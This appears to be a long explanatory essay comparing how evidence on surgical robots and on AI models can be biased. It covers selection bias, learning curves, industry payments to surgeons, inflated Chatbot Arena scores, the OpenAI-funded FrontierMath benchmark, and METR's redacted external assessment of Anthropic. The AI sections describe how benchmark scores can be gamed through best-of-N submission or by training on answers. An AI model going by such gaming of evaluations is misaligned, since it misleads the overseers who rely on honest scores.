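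The method works only if extra distance affects a man's results solely by changing his chance of having robotic surgery. It would fail if healthier people lived near hospitals with robots, or if those hospitals gave better care in other ways.

Ashtari Tafti checked the first possibility with heart attack patients, who are not treated with surgical robots. Those who lived closer to a hospital with a robot were no more likely to survive than those who lived further away. To check the second, Ashtari Tafti looked at men who had prostate surgery from 2006 to 2009 and measured how far they lived from the hospitals that would have a robot in 2010. The distance did not predict their results, but it did predict the results of surgery in 2010, once the robots were there.

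These checks make the assumption plausible, but they can't rule out a change that came at the same time as the robot, such as a new surgeon or a policy of sending all prostate patients home earlier. Horn and colleagues' study has the same limitation. Hospitals with robots also tend to attract patients, so their surgeons get more practice. These changes may account for some of the ten points.

The English result also conflicts less with the Brisbane trial than it seems. Ashtari Tafti measured complications and length of stay, whereas the trial found similar urinary and sexual function with and without the robot. Complications in Brisbane were also less common with the robot, though chance could explain the difference.

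### Which surgeons gained most

Ashtari Tafti also asked whether the robot helped good surgeons more than poor ones. The study measured skill using operations from 2004 to 2007, before the robot had spread. It compared each surgeon's number of adverse events with the number expected given the patients' age and health, and counted surgeons with more than expected as less skilled.

Without the robot, the less skilled surgeons' patients were about six percentage points more likely to have an adverse event, but the gap almost disappeared when surgeons used it. Ashtari Tafti attributes this to the robot taking over tasks that used to separate the best surgeons from the rest, such as holding the instruments steady.

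But the less skilled surgeons used the robot least. In a simulation where they used it as often as their more skilled colleagues, the patients who switched to the robot gained almost five points more than the average patient. The difference in use creates a second kind of selection bias, because better surgeons tend to use the robot and a simple comparison counts the effect of their skill as an effect of the robot.

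Trials with expert surgeons could easily miss much of this benefit. The averages in Ashtari Tafti's study suggest that the better surgeons also gained from the robot, though less than the others, even though Ashtari Tafti describes their gain as not significant. If each group of surgeons treated half the patients, the estimates would fit adverse event rates without the robot of 16 per cent for the better surgeons and 22 per cent for the others, and a rate of 9 per cent for both groups with it. A trial needs about 350 men in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 16 to 9 per cent, and about 120 to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 22 to 9 per cent. The Brisbane trial had 163 men in each group.

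The finding about skill is less secure than the finding that the robot helped on average. Some surgeons will have had a bad record in 2004 to 2007 partly through bad luck, and their results would probably have improved later with any method. The statistical model reduces this problem by pulling extreme records towards the average. Ashtari Tafti also tried a measure of skill based on emergency patients, whom surgeons could not choose, but the result was not significant. That may be because emergency operations are simpler and show less of a surgeon's skill.

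### Too early or too late

A surgeon's results with a new tool also depend on when researchers measure them. For example, a group of surgeons might have a complication rate of 14 per cent in open surgery. With the robot, their rate might be 20 per cent for the first 40 operations and 10 per cent after that. If a trial covers each surgeon's first 40 robotic operations, the robot looks worse, at 20 per cent against 14. If it covers the first 200, the average is 12 per cent and the robot looks slightly better. If it admits only surgeons who have already done 40 robotic operations, the rate is 10 per cent.

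All three results would be correct, but readers go wrong when they confuse the first with the last. The first shows what patients can expect at a hospital that has just bought a robot, and the last shows what a health service might gain in the long run.

It is also hard to say when a surgeon has finished learning. *Robotic versus laparoscopic surgery in hepatobiliary procedures*, a review of liver, gallbladder and bile duct surgery, found that operating time, blood loss and conversions usually fell with experience. But the studies it covered defined proficiency in very different ways, so "experienced" surgeons in two trials may have had different amounts of practice. The problem is worse in trials with few surgeons. Rechtman and colleagues point out that the Brisbane trial had only two, whose experience differed, so the surgeon's skill may have hidden or exaggerated the robot's effect.

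A whole profession can have a learning curve too, as it did with laparoscopic gallbladder surgery. The American surgeons' society SAGES (2025) says a study it organised in the early 1990s identified training and operating skill as the two areas to improve. After years of work on both, bile duct injuries became rarer than in open surgery, so a final judgement based on laparoscopy's first few years would have been wrong.

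Waiting to run a trial also has risks. Once a method is popular, patients refuse to be assigned to a treatment at random, as Tewari found in New York. The results of open surgery may also get worse, because experienced surgeons lose practice and new ones never get much. A late trial could then make the robot look better than it is. The best time to start is probably while surgeons are still learning and patients have no strong preference. If the researchers record how many robotic operations each surgeon has done, as in ROLARR, they can later check whether the result changes with experience.

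### Difficult gallbladders

Studies of gallbladder removal differ in who operated, how ill the patients were, and how researchers judged difficulty. In the Medicare data that suggested more bile duct injuries with the robot, most surgeons who used it had done so fewer than ten times. A study published in 2026 looked only at surgeons who were proficient in both robotic and laparoscopic surgery, so the learning curve can explain little of any difference it found between the two methods.

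*Robotic cholecystectomy benefits high-risk and higher-BMI patients but costs more* (Painter, 2026) reports that those surgeons had fewer serious complications with the robot and converted fewer operations to open surgery. Most of the benefit was in technically difficult cases and heavier patients. Leaner patients with easier operations did no better with the robot, and the robot cost more at every level of risk.

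Two other studies from 2026 found a similar pattern. epocrates' *Robotic surgery may pay off in complex gallbladder cases* (2026) summarises research by Caldwell and colleagues on 863 patients at one specialist centre. The complex cases included patients whose earlier gallbladder operation had been abandoned or only partly completed. In complex cases, the odds of an unplanned procedure afterwards, such as clearing or draining the bile ducts, were more than four times as high after laparoscopy as after robotic surgery. Other patients had similar results with either method.

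Treating a complex case cost almost the same in total with the robot ($14,476) as with laparoscopy ($14,309), because fewer later procedures offset the more expensive operation. The remaining cases cost $11,416 with the robot and $9,925 with laparoscopy. Painter found no level of risk at which the robot paid for itself, so the saving may depend on how much of the later care researchers count.

The largest of the three studies used records of 23,513 patients from the Mayo Clinic's hospitals. The American College of Surgeons' *Robotic Cholecystectomy May Reduce Bile Duct Injury in Complex Cases* (2026) reports that 0.65 per cent of robotic patients and 1.02 per cent of laparoscopic patients had a bile duct injury. Surgeons had used the robot more often on badly inflamed gallbladders, which should have made its results look worse. Among patients with acute inflammation, the odds of an injury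 were 71 per cent lower with the robot after adjustment for severity, the surgeon's number of cases and the learning curve.

That last estimate is imprecise. Its interval runs from 22 to 93 per cent lower, and the whole robotic group had only 23 injuries. The laparoscopic injury rate in the Mayo study was about five times the rate in the Medicare study. The Medicare researchers counted only injuries that needed surgical repair, and the Mayo team probably counted milder ones too. The robot could in principle reduce minor leaks without reducing severe injuries.

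In their Medicare study, Mullens and colleagues found more injuries with the robot in every risk group. They grouped patients by their chance of a poor result, not by the state of the gallbladder, so their findings don't necessarily contradict the idea that the robot helps in hard cases. A frail 85-year-old's gallbladder may be easier to remove than a healthy 40-year-old's, which may be stuck to everything around it.

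Which operation gets the harder patients also varies from one set of records to another. OR Manager (2025) reports that researchers who found more complications after robotic gallbladder removal thought harder cases and the learning curve might explain them. But in national American data for 2022, the laparoscopic patients were slightly older and more often male, according to Physician's Weekly. Readers can't tell which operation a new study's bias favors without looking at its patients.

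If the benefit is limited to hard cases, two sound studies can report very different average benefits. Suppose the robot reduces complications from 20 to 14 per cent in difficult cases and leaves them at 5 per cent in easy ones. At a hospital where one case in five is difficult, the overall rate falls from 8 to 6.8 per cent, a change the hospital could easily miss. At a referral centre where four in five are difficult, it falls from 17 to 12.2 per cent.

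For now, the evidence favours using the robot selectively, for difficult gallbladders and by surgeons who know it well, as the review *Robotic Cholecystectomy* also recommends. But surgeons need practice to reach that level, and they often start with easy cases. OR Manager (2023), reporting on the first Medicare study, noted that such practice may not be justified when laparoscopy would be predictably safe. Patients in these easy cases take on the extra risk so that later patients with difficult gallbladders can benefit. Simulators and close supervision might reduce that risk, but surgeons would still have to do some of their learning on patients.

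### Which results can both be right?

Selection bias is the best explanation when a difference shrinks as researchers compare more similar patients. The sexual function gap in Victoria and the robot's apparent survival advantage in Intuitive's insurance data both shrank this way. In such cases the adjusted figure should replace the raw one, and a good randomised trial should carry more weight than either.

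The gallbladder studies probably disagree mostly because the robot's effect depends on the surgeon. Beginners may well injure more bile ducts with the robot than with laparoscopy, while experts may injure fewer in badly inflamed cases. Differences between surgeons may also help explain why the robot's effect on complications looked larger across England than in Brisbane. The evidence for this is weaker, because it comes from one study and the complications measured in the two places weren't the same.

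Other studies only seem to disagree because they compared the robot with different kinds of surgery. Ashtari Tafti compared it mostly with open surgery, so part of the shorter hospital stay comes from smaller incisions. RIVAL compared robotic hernia repair with laparoscopy and found no clear early benefit. RIVAL's result is more relevant to a surgeon who already does a good laparoscopic repair.

None of these explanations fully accounts for the different continence results in the São Paulo and Brisbane trials. Both trials randomly assigned men to robotic or open surgery, so the difference cannot be due to how surgeons selected patients or what the robot was compared with. São Paulo's looser definition of continence and Brisbane's reliance on two surgeons may explain part of it. The Victorian registry's results are closer to Brisbane's, which is some reason to doubt that São Paulo's very large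 benefit would appear elsewhere. A trial with many surgeons, and with assessors who did not know which operation each man had, would be much more informative than another registry.

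## Who paid for the evidence, on surgical robots and on AI?

Studies of surgical robots may also disagree because of who paid their authors. Intuitive paid many of the surgeons who published research on its da Vinci robot, and about half of the papers in one large sample did not declare a payment to at least one author. Surgeons who wrote favourable papers tended to receive more, but it is much harder to tell whether the money changed their conclusions. AI developers measure and publish many of their own models' scores, pay for some benchmarks, and can limit what outside evaluators publish.

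Someone who produces or judges evidence has a conflict of interest if they have a financial or career stake in the result. That stake gives readers a reason to check the result more carefully, but it does not make the result wrong. The hernia guideline *Update of Guidelines for laparoscopic treatment* takes this view of payments from Intuitive in research on robotic repair. Showing bias requires showing that the result would have been different without the stake.

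### What the payment records show

Anyone can look up what an American surgeon receives from industry. Under the Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010, makers of drugs and medical devices must report what they pay doctors and teaching hospitals. The reports start in 2013, and the government publishes them in a database called Open Payments.

*Trends in industry payments and volume and distribution of robot-assisted surgeries* (Noyes, Myneni and colleagues, 2025) reports that makers of general surgery robots paid doctors and teaching hospitals $236 million between 2015 and 2020. About $186 million went to 9,673 doctors, an average of roughly $19,000 each over six years, and the rest went to 659 teaching hospitals. Two thirds of the money was for education and training, a broad category that also included grants and paid services other than consulting. Another fifth was for food and travel.

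A few surgeons received far more than the average. *Papers about robotic surgery outcomes may be swayed by payments* (2018), a Skeptical Scalpel blog post about a University of Michigan paper, reports that the 20 surgeons Intuitive paid the most in 2015 received a median of almost $142,000.

Many authors did not tell readers about such payments. *Assessment of conflicts of interest in robotic surgical studies* (2017) covers 458 studies published in 2015, each with at least one American author. The researchers compared the authors' declarations with the payments companies had reported making to them in the previous two years. In 240 studies (52 per cent), at least one author had received a payment that the paper did not declare. Of those papers, 183 declared no conflict of interest and 57 had no statement about conflicts.

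Some of these omissions were probably innocent. Noyes and colleagues note that doctors who receive small payments, such as meals and travel, tend to under-report them. The database can also be wrong, because companies supply the entries and many doctors never check them.

Some surgeons also seem not to regard paid teaching as a conflict of interest. *Definition of compartment-based radical surgery in uterine cancer*, a paper on a robotic technique, declares no conflicts, but then discloses that Intuitive paid one of its authors fees or expenses for training gynaecology departments from 2011 to 2013.

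### Did paid authors reach more favourable conclusions?

Twelve of the 20 highest-paid surgeons had published 37 papers about the robot between them. According to Skeptical Scalpel, 27 of the papers were strongly favourable, nine were equivocal and one was negative. These figures don't show whether payment influenced the conclusions, because they leave out papers on the same operations by unpaid surgeons, who might have been just as enthusiastic. All but one of the 37 papers were observational, so selection bias could have made the robot look good regardless of who paid the authors.

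*Robotics, money and research* does have a comparison group. Its researchers sorted 52 papers on robotic weight-loss surgery, published between 2018 and 2022, by whether they favoured the robot, then looked up the authors' payments (OR Manager, 2025). More than 75 per cent of authors on favourable papers had a financial conflict, a significantly higher share than among the other authors. Only 32 per cent of authors on favourable papers disclosed their ties accurately, compared with 70 per cent of the others.

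People who wrote favourable papers also received more money from Intuitive, and their payments were more likely to rise in the year after publication. The researchers concluded that payments had influenced the literature. That may be true, but the same pattern would appear if the company simply hired surgeons who already liked the robot.

Suppose 100 surgeons study the robot and all report their results honestly. Half do well with it and publish favourable papers, and the other half do not. The company then looks for surgeons to train others and prefers those who do well, so it hires 20 from the first half and five from the second. As a result, 80 per cent of the paid surgeons have published favourable papers, compared with 40 per cent of the unpaid ones, although the money did not change anyone's conclusion.

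The rise in payments after publication also fits this explanation, because the company can learn from favourable papers which surgeons to hire. But surgeons who know that favourable papers tend to lead to paid work have a motive to write them, even if nobody offers a reward.

Gallbladder research shows a similar link. *The impact of disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2023) covers studies that compared robotic and laparoscopic removal. It reports that average payments were higher for one group of authors, apparently those whose papers favoured the robot. Surgeons' enthusiasm for the robot could also explain this link. A stronger test would compare paid and unpaid authors who studied the same operation in the same way, or have unpaid researchers reanalyse the paid authors' data.

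In the 2017 study, papers with undeclared payments from Intuitive had 4.29 times the odds of recommending robotic surgery as papers that declared the company's funding (95 per cent confidence interval 2.55 to 7.21). If half of the papers that declared the money recommended the robot, about 81 per cent of the others would have done so. Both groups had received money, so the ratio does not measure the effect of being paid. But it suggests that readers who distrust only papers with a declared conflict will be distrusting the ones less likely to recommend the robot.

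### How money can affect the evidence when everyone is honest

Most of the money Noyes and colleagues counted was for education and training, which surgeons need. This training includes proctoring, in which an experienced surgeon supervises a colleague's first operations. Hospitals do not always want to pay for proctoring, so the manufacturer does.

This probably makes early operations safer, but it also means the surgeons who know the robot best often earn money from its spread. They are the obvious people to run studies, review papers and write guidelines. Manufacturers also have little reason to spend course time on when a surgeon should use ordinary laparoscopy instead. Noyes and colleagues warn that paid training may lead surgeons to use new technology more, regardless of the evidence.

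In New York State, robotic operations on the digestive system rose by 182 per cent between 2015 and 2019, while annual payments to general surgeons rose from about $618,000 to $1.54 million. Noyes and colleagues think the timing suggests that payments increased robot use, but their data only weakly support this. The upward trend in payments was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and growing robot use could instead have increased payments, since a company has more people to train when more surgeons take up its robot.

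Gynaecology is a counterexample, because payments to New York gynaecologists fell from about $142,000 to $39,000 a year over the same period while their robotic operations rose by 75 per cent. Noyes and colleagues suggest that companies had less need to encourage robotic surgery in specialties where its advantages over open surgery were better established.

A manufacturer that funds research can affect the evidence before a study begins, by choosing to support studies in which its product is likely to do well. Robotic surgery usually looks better when it is compared with open surgery rather than laparoscopy, when the measure is blood loss rather than survival, and when the surgeons are experts rather than beginners. A sponsor who made all three favorable choices could publish an accurate result that was of little use to most hospitals.

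Manufacturers can also choose which results to publicise. Intuitive supplied text and images for many of the hospital websites that advertised the robot. On its own site, it promotes COMPARE, a meta-analysis of 230 publications on cancer surgery that covers more than 1.1 million robotic operations and 2.6 million others. Randomised trials of surgical robots have been far too small to account for millions of patients, so nearly all of these must come from observational studies, in which a large sample does not protect against selection bias.

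### When the company pays and the result is disappointing

Noyes and colleagues acknowledge that research on drugs and devices is extremely expensive and would be almost impossible without company funding. They add that a company should want unbiased research, because it needs to know where its product works. A manufacturer that learns early that its robot performs poorly in one operation can improve the robot or focus on other operations.

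Company funding does not guarantee a result that favours the company. The Intuitive Foundation helped pay for RACC, which found about the same recovery after robotic and open surgery for cervical cancer. Medtronic, which makes instruments for laparoscopy, helped pay for LACC, the trial in which more women died after keyhole surgery than after open surgery. Both trials assigned patients at random, so neither the company nor the surgeons could choose healthier patients for the new method.

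These examples show that funded trials can produce results their sponsors don't want, but not how often. Noyes and colleagues cite earlier evidence that researchers with industry funding reliably publish findings that favour their sponsors. That could be partly because sponsors back products that work, and partly because disappointing studies go unpublished.

Robot makers seem to have paid for little outside research. It made up 1.4 per cent of the payments that Noyes and colleagues counted, or about $1 for every $48 spent on education and training. Both are payments to outsiders, and the companies spent far more on teaching surgeons to use the robot than on helping hospitals study it. Noyes and colleagues also compare the research payments, which were 0.02 per cent of the companies' annual US revenue, with the 5 to 15 per cent of revenue that large device companies spend on research and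 development. That comparison is less informative and unfair, because development budgets include the companies' own engineering, while the 0.02 per cent covers only research payments to teaching hospitals.

### Publishing the best of ten scores

AI developers usually announce a new model with a list of benchmark scores that they selected and measured themselves. The scores may be accurate, but the developer can leave out benchmarks where the model did badly. A public leaderboard seems to solve this problem because someone else runs the test.

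Chatbot Arena became one of the best-known leaderboards. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the gap between two models' scores determines how often one beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

If two models have the same score, each should win half the time. A model 100 points ahead should win about 64 per cent of the time.

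*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, describes an undisclosed policy that let a few developers privately test several models on the site and publish only the score they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among those that benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points.

Publishing only the best score inflates it, even if all the versions are equally good. If a developer submits ten copies of one model, their scores will differ slightly because different people ask each copy different questions. If chance typically moves a score ten points up or down (one standard deviation), the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. The gain can be larger if the versions really differ, but then part of it is a real improvement.

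Singh and colleagues also tested this on the live site by submitting several private versions of their own. They found that a developer could gain an advantage even when the versions were identical or nearly identical. This is stronger evidence of bias than any of the surgical payment studies provides, because the score changed while the model stayed practically the same.

The site's operators disputed the analysis and said any developer was welcome to submit more models. Trying several versions and releasing the one people like best is ordinary product development, and users benefit if that version is better. This is a good defence of private testing, but a weaker defence of publishing the score that got the version chosen, since that score includes some luck. Counting only votes cast after the developer chose a version would remove most of the luck. The offer to accept more models does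 little for a developer that did not know about the policy or could not afford to build ten versions.

### The benchmark that OpenAI paid for

A developer can also pay for the test itself. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it.

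Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the statements and solutions for 250 of them, and would get only the statements for the other 50, which Epoch was still preparing. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else.

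Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who had paid. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3, a model that set a record on the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known that OpenAI was involved. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with them and could have told them that the sponsor was an AI company.

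Epoch had sensible reasons to accept the money. Producing hundreds of original problems at this level is expensive, and Epoch had approached several possible funders before agreeing terms with OpenAI, which also supplied technical expertise. Without a sponsor, the benchmark might have been much easier or might not have existed.

Still, a developer that has the answers could train a model on them, and the model would then do better on the benchmark than on new problems of the same difficulty. Even without such training, the developer could test several versions of a model on the problems and release the one with the best score, which would inflate the score as on Chatbot Arena.

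There is no good evidence that OpenAI did either. It had a verbal agreement with Epoch not to train on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for it before testing the model on held-back problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

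Holding back solutions offers protection, but 50 problems allow only a rough check. If a model solved a quarter of them, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way. That would expose a model that had memorised most of the answers, but a modest advantage could easily go unnoticed.

### An outside evaluator at Anthropic

Some questions about AI, such as how much it speeds up building better AI, can only be answered with a developer's internal records. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, began giving such records to METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems.

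Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent 11 weeks holding around 15 interviews and reviewing data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple was 1.3 or 3, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

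Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. The report states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because other AI developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) cites a response by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up. The second concern has some force, because if rapid progress in AI is dangerous, publishing instructions for going faster could make the danger worse. But someone outside the company cannot tell which concern led to a particular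 redaction.

The public evidence is much less conclusive than METR's overall judgement. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. These figures alone are consistent with progress having barely accelerated or having nearly tripled in pace. METR's estimate of about two also depends on evidence that the public cannot see.

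The index is also a surrogate, because it does not measure how much more useful the models are in practice. Staff impressions were even less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, and METR treated these estimates as very loose evidence.

METR's access still revealed information that Anthropic's public report had left out. In August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low,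 but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In May 2026, METR had already judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. Anthropic could veto a METR review of another part of the August report, but in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that the company made no redactions and that they did not change any of their conclusions during Anthropic's review. This is reasonable evidence that METR does not simply tell Anthropic what it wants to hear.

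Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Bot Mutiny adds that METR took no payment for the assessment but received free use of Anthropic's models, and that one team member declined a job offer from the company. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

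These ties give METR a stake, but its published criticisms suggest that they have not silenced it. Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, is harder to answer. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing a bad result, but the public did not get an answer.

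Cotra (2026) had described the problem in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, accepts that outside scientists must generally trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should see the evidence so they don't have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. Cotra says publishing the evidence would also help people tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) instead defends letting evaluators see confidential material and publish their reasoned conclusions, because some of the evidence could help malicious people or competitors.

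### Who controls the evidence?

The table compares the two fields on four points that affect how easily outsiders can check a company's claims.

| | Surgical robots | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the test? | Researchers and funders for most trials; the maker for studies it submits to regulators | Developers for the scores they announce; outside groups for many benchmarks, sometimes with a developer's money |
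| Who holds the data? | Hospitals, insurers, registries and trial teams | Developers hold internal records and unreleased models; outsiders can test released models |
| Who may publish? | Researchers who use registries or insurance records do not need the maker's permission | Outsiders who test released models; evaluators with internal access may have to accept redactions |
| Is disclosure of payments compulsory? | Yes, in the US, for makers' payments to doctors and teaching hospitals | The Sunshine Act does not cover developers' payments to people who write or run general AI benchmarks |

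Who holds the data probably matters most. Researchers found the extra bile duct injuries in Medicare records, and used cancer registries to confirm the higher death rate after keyhole surgery for cervical cancer. Intuitive could criticise those studies but could not stop them by withholding data. No public registry records how fast Anthropic's unreleased models are improving, so METR could study that only with the company's cooperation.

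Outsiders can test released AI models more easily than they can test surgery. Someone with a good set of questions can test several companies' models in days without putting a patient at risk, whereas the LACC trial took nine years to produce a warning. Epoch could test OpenAI's models and publish the scores even though OpenAI owned the problems. A developer that exaggerates what a released model can do therefore risks being found out quickly.

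Disclosure rules differ more sharply between the two fields. Surgical societies have requirements beyond the law. SAGES, for example, requires people to disclose their relationships with industry, according to *Disclosure of Conflict of Interest at a Professional Surgical Society Annual Meeting* (Chhabra, Madan and Tichansky, 2025). AI companies have made voluntary promises, including a pledge to work with independent evaluators, which is part of an agreement with the White House that Anthropic signed.

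Despite compulsory reporting, surgeons left payments undeclared in the 240 papers. The reporting did allow other researchers to discover the omissions without asking Intuitive or the surgeons. Nobody could do the same study of AI benchmarks, because there is no public record of what developers pay benchmark creators. Readers learned who had paid for FrontierMath only after OpenAI allowed Epoch to tell them.

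## Is AI being adopted ahead of proof in the same way?

In some ways, AI is also being adopted ahead of proof. Many chief executives admit buying technology before they understand its value, and the FDA has authorised more than a thousand AI medical devices, few of which are known to have had a trial measuring patient outcomes. But more executives say they invest in AI because they expect a return than because they feel pressured to. Surgical robots that operate on their own are still being tested on animals and animal organs.

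### Why companies say they buy AI

Hospitals were more likely to buy a surgical robot if their nearest neighbour already had one, and executives describe a similar pressure with AI. IBM (2025) surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries, and 64 per cent agreed that the risk of falling behind drives them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. The question was about technology in general, so some may have been thinking of technologies other than AI. Only 37 per cent thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow".

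IBM's *Chief AI Officers solving the AI ROI puzzle* (2025) found that 68 per cent of chief AI officers start AI projects even if they cannot assess the impact. This can be reasonable, because nobody can measure a new use of AI without trying it. The risk is much greater if a company gives the tool to everyone without a small trial first.

The consulting firm BCG asked about motives more directly for *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), in which 640 chief executives chose the statement that best described how they felt about investing in AI. In every region, more were confident that AI would pay off than felt pressured to act or risk falling behind. The shares were 44 and 26 per cent in Britain, 52 and 23 per cent in the United States, and 76 and 3 per cent in India.

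Executives, like surgeons, may not want to admit copying their rivals, so these surveys are weaker evidence about motives than Li and colleagues' records of which hospitals bought robots.

BCG also asked 2,360 executives what their organisations would do if AI brought no financial return within a year, and only 6 per cent said they would pull back. A year may be too short to judge a large investment, so this does not prove that they would ignore bad results. But BCG classed about 70 per cent of the chief executives as "pragmatists" who invest only when they see clear value and low risk, and such people would presumably be more willing to stop. Half of the chief executives believed that their jobs depended on getting AI right, which may make it harder for them to give up.

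Chief executives still feared falling behind in 2026. A Cisco survey of 2,500 of them found record confidence in AI and record anxiety about moving too slowly (Carey, 2026, *CEOs Bullish on AI But Fear They’re Falling Behind, Cisco Research Finds*). According to The National (2026), the software company Dataiku concluded from its own survey that chief executives now worry more about being held accountable for AI. If Dataiku is right, buyers should start asking for better evidence.

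All four companies sell AI, or equipment or advice for using it, so they benefit when executives worry about adopting AI late. A survey like the 2025 study is also a form of advertising. In its foreword, IBM's vice chairman wrote that leaders who don't use AI are "making a conscious business decision not to compete".

There is less evidence on whether advertising sells AI, or whether customers take AI as a sign of quality. Yoon and Kim linked television advertisements to robotic operations, and Horn and colleagues counted the patients a hospital gained after buying a robot, but the AI surveys contain no comparable data. Companies in McKinsey's 2026 survey named customer satisfaction and standing out from competitors among the main benefits of AI, but better products would explain that just as well as the appeal of the AI label would.

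*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, describes a lawsuit over TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The suit alleges that the president of Acclarent, which sold TruDi, pushed to add AI "as a marketing tool". Acclarent denies the allegations, and the former president did not respond to Reuters. Surgeons sometimes say similar things about robots. In Becker's *The spine technologies surgeons say are overhyped*, the spine surgeon Lali Sekhon calls spine robots "million dollar drill guides and good for marketing".

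### Use has grown faster than profit

Estimates of AI use depend on who is surveyed and how often they must use it to be counted. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53 per cent of US employees said they used it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily.

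The consulting firm McKinsey got a much higher figure. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten of its 1,719 respondents worked for organisations that regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. More than a third of the respondents worked for organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, whereas most US businesses are small.

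McKinsey's survey is more useful for comparing use with results. The share of respondents whose organisations were scaling AI up across the business rose from 38 to 44 per cent in a year. But the share who attributed any operating profit to AI stayed at about 37 per cent. The share who attributed at least 5 per cent of operating profit to it and called its impact significant stayed at about 6 per cent. Meanwhile, 80 per cent said AI had made them personally more productive.

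These answers can all be true. Suppose wages make up 30 per cent of a company's revenue, and AI saves each worker one hour in a 40-hour week. If the company turns every saved hour into lower wage costs, it saves 0.75 per cent of revenue. BCG's respondents expected to spend an average of 1.7 per cent of revenue on AI in 2026, so a company spending that much would lose money on AI that year, even though its staff were right that they worked faster. It would need to save about 2.3 hours per worker each week to break even. Some of the spending would go on equipment and training that last for years, so the company might do better later.

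Self-reports are good evidence of whether people use AI and how they feel about it, but much poorer evidence of its effect, because few people know what they would have achieved without it. METR, for example, gave little weight to Anthropic employees' guesses about how much faster AI made them. McKinsey surveyed people at all levels, and many of them probably could not say how AI had affected their company's profit. Even a finance director who saw profit rise after the company adopted AI would not know what it would have been otherwise.

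Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Roland Berger's *Getting up to speed on AI* reports that in another survey from January 2026, 54 per cent of executives said their companies got substantial value from data and AI, up from 47 per cent a year earlier. That question includes ordinary data analysis and doesn't mention profit. Tom's Hardware reports a survey of 6,000 executives in which more than 80 per cent of companies had seen no productivity gains from AI. Stefano Puntoni, who works on a regular survey of companies' AI use, told Knowledge at Wharton to take its findings "with a pinch of salt" because they reflect people's feelings about AI, which are positive.

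Executives have also expected AI to reduce workforces more often than it has. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 per cent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year, but in 2026 only 14 per cent said that it had. Even so, 39 per cent expected a reduction in the year ahead.

The flat profit figure does not show that AI is failing. It counts companies where AI had any effect on profit, so it would miss larger gains at companies that already had some. Many organisations had only recently moved beyond pilots and may need more practice, just as surgeons needed dozens of cases before the robot saved them time. Tinkoff and colleagues found that almost three quarters of the most successful companies had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the rest. Redesign may make AI profitable, but well-run companies may also be better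 at both redesigning work and profiting from AI. The same selection bias made robotic surgery look good when better surgeons used it.

### Over a thousand medical devices, few outcome trials

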